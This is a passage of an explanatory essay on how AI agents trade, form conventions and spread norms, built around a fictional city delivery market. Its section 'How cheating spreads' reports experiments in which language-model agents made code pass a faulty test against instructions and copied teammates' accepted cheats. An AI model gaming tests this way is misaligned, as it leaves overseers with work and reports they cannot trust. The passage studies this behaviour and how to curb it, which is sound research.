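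Sellers can create frictions too. They found ways to make their offers harder to compare on the Internet, where many economists had expected easy price comparison to eliminate price differences. One person can also use many agents to pose as many customers, which would undermine the reputations that Wagner's server depends on. Checking that each account belongs to a different person would help, but people would lose some of the anonymity that can protect them in negotiations.

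Who provides the agent also matters. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which work for a user across many platforms, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers. A bowling-shoe agent may work better on its own platform, but it may also steer customers towards offers that benefit the platform. This would limit the free choice of partners that the contract principle requires.

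### What happens when language models trade

Experiments give mixed evidence on how well such markets work. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which some agents represented customers and others businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. The agents could search, exchange messages, propose orders and pay. Leading models came close to the best possible outcome for customers only under ideal search conditions, and their performance fell sharply as the market grew.

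All the models also tended to accept the first proposal they received, so responding quickly gave an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than offering better quality. A restaurant in such a market would do better to invest in a faster agent than in better food, much as share traders invested in faster cables. Collecting proposals for a minute and delivering them together, like the batches that Budish and colleagues proposed for share orders, might also help.

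*Artificial Institutions* (2026) tested a market that collects offers in this way, known as a call market, along with four other designs. Four families of models traded in groups of four buyers and four sellers, which produced 1,000 observations, each of one market over one trading period. The call market performed well because it sorts all bids and asking prices before anyone trades, so the buyers willing to pay most trade with the sellers willing to accept least.

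A smaller example shows why sorting helps. Two buyers value a parcel slot at $10 and $6, and two sellers would accept $3 and $7. If all four name their true limits, a call market matches the $10 buyer with the $3 seller, for a gain of $7, and makes no other trade. Random pairing may instead match the $10 buyer with the $7 seller and the $6 buyer with the $3 seller, which allows one more trade than the call market but reduces the total gain to $6.

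Who gains also depends on what the agents can see. In one market in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), the total gain was always 260 per period, and prices determined only how customers and firms split it. In another, high prices also put customers off buying, and the resulting loss of welfare depended on how the market presented information to the agents. Compared with ordinary competition, one version of this market lost 12.9% of welfare and two others lost 15%. Firms acting together as a monopoly would have caused a loss of 13.7%. In the two worst versions, the agents set prices above the level that would have maximised their joint profit, which harmed customers and left the firms with less than they could have earned. Fines reduced collusion in the Cournot experiment, and a market's operator may also be able to lower prices by changing what it shows the firms'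 agents.

Agents can also trade real goods. In Project Deal, agents instructed to buy and sell closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in a week, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. In Strange Loop Canon's experience, agents given a choice often prefer to do a job themselves, and they judge their own abilities poorly. Wagner's contract principle borrows Adam Smith's idea that people naturally tend to barter and exchange. If language-model agents lack this tendency, permission to trade will not be enough to create a market. For example, Heron's agent may drive a parcel across the city because it never asks Castle, which could deliver it for half the cost.

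## How conventions form without a designer

Heron's agent can pick up habits from the agents it meets, even if it never considers asking Castle for help. Suppose the city has lanes where two vans can pass only if both keep left or both keep right. Neither side is better, and the council has made no rule. After some months of blocked lanes, all the vans may end up keeping to the same side.

*Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema et al., 2020) gives the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention. A pattern of behavior is a convention if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it provided the others do, and if all of this is common knowledge in the group. A convention about lanes is a spontaneous order in Hayek's sense. It needs no fines, because a van that keeps left among vans that keep right gets stuck.

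### Playing what has earned most so far

A designer could choose the side in advance and build it into the vans as a social law. In *On the emergence of social conventions*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) studied how agents could arrive at a convention themselves. They gave each agent a learning rule called highest cumulative reward. The agent adds up the reward it has received from each action and chooses the action with the higher total.

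Suppose four vans meet in pairs. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and earn 1 each. Otherwise, they block each other and lose 1 each. When a van's totals for left and right are equal, it stays with its current side. Vans 1 and 2 start by keeping left, and vans 3 and 4 start by keeping right.

| Meeting | Vans | Result | Totals afterwards (left, right) | Vans now keeping left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
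| 1 | 1 and 3 | Blocked, and both switch | Van 1: −1, 0. Van 3: 0, −1 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | Pass | Van 2: 1, 0. Van 3: 1, −1 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | Blocked, and van 4 switches | Van 3: 0, −1. Van 4: 0, −1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | Blocked, but neither switches | Van 1: −1, −1. Van 2: 0, 0 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 5 | 1 and 3 | Blocked, and van 1 switches | Van 1: −1, −2. Van 3: −1, −1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

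From then on every meeting succeeds and raises the total for the left, so no van has a reason to switch. The left won by luck, because the right could have won by the same steps if vans 1 and 4 had met second, when both were keeping right.

Two vans that started on opposite sides and met only each other would never agree, because they would always lose and switch together. Meetings with other vans break this deadlock. Van 2 kept left after its clash with van 1 because it had already earned 1 by passing van 3.

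Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that populations following this rule reach a convention in two-action coordination games like this one. The probability of reaching one can be made arbitrarily close to 1 by running the process long enough, and the agents then keep to the convention. The convention also gives each agent at least its maxmin value, the most it could have guaranteed itself whatever its partners did. This is a low standard, since meeting at the harbour would satisfy it even though Heron and Castle would both prefer the station.

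The theorem doesn't guarantee that agreement will come soon. *Predicting the expected behavior of agents that learn about agents* describes one of the 1997 experiments, in which 100 agents met in random pairs. The researchers counted the trials in which at least 95 agents had agreed after 1,600 iterations, and found fewer when agents waited longer before updating their choices. Old information slowed agreement here, just as it unsettled the vans at the charging stations.

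Other learning rules also produce conventions. *The Explanation of Social Conventions by Melioration Learning* (Zschache, 2017) obtained them with a form of reward learning with better support from studies of behaviour. *Modeling the Emergence and Convergence of Norms* (Brooks and colleagues, 2011) derived equations that predict how often a population will reach each possible norm and how long it will take. The predictions matched large simulations.

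### Which norms resist invasion

A convention lasts only if a newcomer cannot do better by ignoring it. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) test for this with evolutionary game theory, which models how successful strategies spread through a population. A norm is evolutionarily stable if, once most agents follow it, they earn more than any small group that does not.

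In their example, two cars reach a junction at the same time, one on the left and one on the right. A car that stops gets 0.7. A car that goes gets 1 if the other stops and 0 if they collide. There are four possible norms: never give way, always give way, give way to the car on the right, and give way to the car on the left. If each car is equally likely to come from either side, their payoffs give these averages:

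| Norm that nearly all cars follow | What its followers earn | Most successful newcomer | What the newcomer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never give way | 0 | Always gives way | 0.7 |
| Always give way | 0.7 | Never gives way | 1 |
| Give way to the right | 0.85 | Always gives way | 0.7 |
| Give way to the left | 0.85 | Always gives way | 0.7 |

Only the last two norms are stable. A car that gives way to the left when the others give way to the right earns just 0.35, because it collides half the time and stops needlessly the other half.

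To model how norms spread, Morales and colleagues compare each norm's average payoff *f* with the population's average θ. If a share *F* of the cars follows a norm, the share in the next generation is

F′ = F + F(f − θ)

Suppose a quarter of the cars follow each norm. Cars that always give way earn 0.7, while the population averages 0.6, so their share rises from 25% to 27.5%. As they multiply, going first becomes safer, and the earnings of cars following the other norms catch up. If giving way to the right is then slightly more common than giving way to the left, its followers meet each other more often and earn more, so its lead grows.

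A stable norm can be unfair. Suppose Castle's depot is placed so that its vans always approach the junction from Heron's right. Under "give way to the right", Castle gets 1 and Heron gets 0.7 every time they meet. Heron still complies, since refusing to stop would give it 0.

### Punishing those who do not punish

A car that ignores a junction norm hurts itself, but a firm that double-parks benefits. A norm against double-parking therefore needs someone to punish violators, and because punishing takes effort, each firm would prefer to leave it to the others.

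The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). His players differed in boldness, which determined how readily they cheated, and in vengefulness, which determined how often they punished cheaters they saw. A player who cheated gained 3 points, and every other player lost 1. When a player punished a cheater, the cheater lost 9 points and the punisher lost 2. Successful players had more descendants in the next generation. The norm against cheating usually failed to last, because players who never punished anyone avoided the 2-point loss.

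Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which players could also punish anyone who saw a cheat and did nothing. Suppose Heron's agent sees a van double-park. If it looks away, there is a 50% chance that Castle's agent notices and, if so, a 50% chance that Castle's agent punishes it. With Axelrod's payoffs, looking away lowers Heron's payoff by an average of 0.5 × 0.5 × 9 = 2.25, while punishing the van lowers it by 2. Heron now does better by punishing, and in Axelrod's runs the norm became established. But the metanorm needs some vengeful players to begin with, because if nobody punishes cheats, nobody is likely to punish those who ignore them either.

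Anagnou and Salge describe a version by Horiguchi and colleagues in which language-model agents also developed metanorms. But when prompts made the agents very bold and very vengeful, almost all of them cheated in two of the ten runs, and they punished those who punished cheating, apparently because they judged such punishment disruptive. Punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, so a metanorm may protect a bad norm as effectively as a good one.

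Models also differ in how well they use punishment. In a giving game that Anagnou and Salge also describe, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher when they had the option to punish. Agents built on Gemini 1.5 Flash punished too much and lost resources.

### Naming games among language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models form conventions in the naming game. At each meeting, two random agents from a population of 24 each choose one of ten letters. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they differ. Each agent sees the results of its last five meetings and is told to maximise its own points. The prompt doesn't mention a wider population.

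Each population used one of four models. Every model's populations settled on a shared letter, and with three of the models they did so by the fifteenth round of play across the population. Agents also reached agreement in groups of 200 and with 26 letters.

Some letters became the convention more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. For example, Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M chose M 50.8% of the time on their first move, which is consistent with having no preference. But an agent that failed with M and then with Q returned to M 84.8% of the time, while one that failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45.1% of the time. By the third meeting this asymmetry favoured M, and each success with M made it more common. Testing the model alone on its first move would have missed this bias.

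A committed minority, whose members always make the same choice, can overturn a convention. Suppose many agents meet random partners to swap parcels, and all of them go to the harbour, where a successful meeting is worth 2 to each. If a share *p* switches permanently to the station, where a meeting is worth 3, each of the other agents can expect 3*p* at the station and 2(1 − *p*) at the harbour. The station becomes the better choice for them once *p* exceeds 40%. Moving a population from the station to the harbour would require a committed share above 60%.

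The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention among language models can be far smaller or larger than this calculation suggests. In the naming game, it ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2, compared with about 25% in an experiment on people. Conventions that a model favoured were harder to overturn, and Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their less favoured convention without any committed agents.

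### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions emerged spontaneously. They argue that the simulation's code made agents keep the last letter that matched, so choosing it again was trivial. They also suspect that the models' training data included descriptions of such games. They gave 14 models the game's rules, ten times each. Most identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy, though fewer predicted that everyone would converge.

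Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli say in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that keeping a successful name is a standard part of the naming game. This rule explains how two agents agree, but different pairs may agree on different names. If every agent stuck to its first success, as the models recommended when asked, the population would stay divided. The models also treated the game as one against a single partner. An agent following a memorised script would not give up an established convention when a minority challenged it.

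The reply makes a good case that the models' training did not determine the whole course of the game, but it doesn't rule out that training supplied the habit of repeating successful choices. For Heron and Castle, the source of that habit matters less than whether their agents end up agreeing. The source matters more for claims that language models would invent conventions without being told the reward for matching.

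### Population size and networks

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) examined how the number of agents affects the outcome. To simulate large populations, they recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after every possible recent history. They then ran the game with these probabilities instead of the models. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference, or create one where there had been none.

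Larger populations were more predictable. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 62.6% of runs at the smallest size shown and in every run at the largest. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Larger groups may not correct individual biases in other tasks either. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that the pull of the majority stayed the same or strengthened slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents.

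In these naming games any two agents could meet, but delivery agents mostly deal with a few regular partners. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, gave each of 16 agents three fixed neighbours. Most pairs learned to coordinate, but the population often kept several conventions. Agents that remembered ten meetings settled down after 190 rounds in tightly clustered networks and 615 in less clustered ones, but the tightly clustered networks kept more competing letters. Agents that linked different clusters had the most trouble, because their neighbours followed different conventions.

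The agents also did not quite follow Shoham and Tennenholtz's rule of playing whatever had earned the most. Their choices better fit a rule of playing whatever recent partners had played most often. Such an agent can adopt a convention after seeing others use it, before profiting from it.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, ran the two-word game on networks of up to 100,000 simulated agents. Giving each agent only four neighbours made agreement take up to 12 times as long and occasionally changed which word won. In the network with the most uneven connections, a committed minority typically needed 3% of the population when its members held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they held the least connected positions. A bay steward deals with every firm, so its habits could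 spread through the city much faster than those of a firm with one van.

### How cheating spreads

The conventions in these games were harmless, but agents can copy violations in a similar way. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They were told not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any problem they could not solve as specified. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

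When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when this record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid attributes this to one sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Adding that sentence to the instructions for agents working alone led 30 of 68 to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 when Vaid removed it from a team's instructions.

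Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One example raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Its resistance may not extend to related models or other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

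Agents copied the same cheat at different rates depending on its label. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Agents seem to treat the label as permission, and the code itself shows them a method that works. Removing rejected cheats from the record might therefore help more than labelling them, though Vaid did not test this.

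Warnings also work better before the system has accepted a cheat. When an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test and the rule, 20% cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% cheated if the system had already labeled it as accepted. In another experiment without labels, one cheat in the record led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one programming problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on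 the task. Differences between tasks may partly explain the gap between 44% and 2%, but the experiments that varied only the record or its label do not have this weakness.

Cheating could carry over to new tasks. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The experiments usually began with a planted cheat, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

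Useful conventions and cheating spread in the same way, because agents can copy what works for others without knowing whom it harms. If a carrier in the city fakes a delivery photograph and a shared log marks the delivery as complete, other carriers' agents may learn the trick from the log. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests. The city could similarly confirm deliveries with customers before logging them.

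### When a shared habit is a norm

If all the vans keep right, they may have learned it from each other. They may also run on the same model, trained largely on text from countries where traffic keeps right. Anagnou and Salge propose a way to tell the difference without looking inside the agents. On their definition, a behaviour is a norm if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a regularity in a community.
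2. The members maintain it. They can affect each other, they act as if something is at stake for them, and they can reward or punish each other through that stake.
3. Different communities in similar conditions can settle on different regularities.

Each condition can be tested. For the vans, the city would first check whether their choices become more alike over time. Next, it would widen the lanes so that vans could no longer block each other, and see whether the habit disappeared. If it survived, the city would have to find out whether the vans had ever maintained it, since a norm can persist after enforcement ends. Finally, the city would restart the system many times with fresh agents, and the habit would pass this test if they sometimes settled on the left.

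Anagnou and Salge apply the definition to a study by Zhu and colleagues, in which a model often gave up a correct answer after reading that other participants had all given the same wrong one. The participants were only lines of text and could not react to the model's answer, so the model's conformity was not a norm. Anagnou and Salge call it an emulated regularity, because the model had learned from people's writing to reproduce a habit that people maintain among themselves.

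The naming game with 24 agents meets all three conditions, although the researchers supplied the stake by awarding points. In very large populations, the same game fails the third condition because every run ends with the same word. It seems odd that a convention should stop being a norm when more agents join, even though they still reward each other for following it. The third condition is a better test of whether a different convention could have formed than of whether agents enforce the present one.

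The cheating in Vaid's experiments is harder to classify. Vaid describes the accepted cheat as a group norm, but in most of them an automatic check awarded the labels, and teammates had no direct way to reward or punish each other. By Anagnou and Salge's definition, agents that copy a method from a record may not have a norm.

If the vans' habit comes from a shared model, vans from a new firm that uses another model may not have it, and may learn it only by being blocked. The city council could also predict such a habit by testing the model before any vans meet. If the habit grew out of past meetings, the council would have to observe the vans.

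### Starting from given norms

Designers can combine the two approaches by supplying some norms at the start and letting agents revise them. For example, the system that Morales and colleagues built for junctions detects situations where cars need to coordinate, generates several possible norms for each, and gives different norms to different cars. It then measures how well each norm's followers do and increases the share of cars using the successful ones, so that the norms it finds are ones agents have reason to keep. The earlier system, IRON, kept norms that prevented collisions without measuring whether agents benefited from obeying them.

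Starting with a good norm can spare agents a long period of trial and error and keep them from settling on a poor convention. In the parcel example, the council could recommend the station. Once more than 40% of the agents followed the recommendation, the rest would gain by joining them, so the council would not have to fine anyone. A much smaller share might be enough if the best-connected firms went first. A later change, such as roadworks at the station, would give agents a reason to try somewhere else, and the council could learn from their choices.

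Anyone else can use the same leverage, so a firm with many well-connected agents could push the city towards a meeting place that suits only that firm. Selection by success also leaves out the effects on people who take no part in the game. A norm of driving through junctions at full speed might spread if it saved the vans time, even if it endangered pedestrians.

The council therefore has to decide which norms agents may revise. It can safely let them choose where to swap parcels or which side of a lane to use, as long as the alternatives are equally good for everyone else. It should keep control of the rule that reserves a bay for ambulances, because any van that breaks it gains a parking space, and other vans can learn to do the same.
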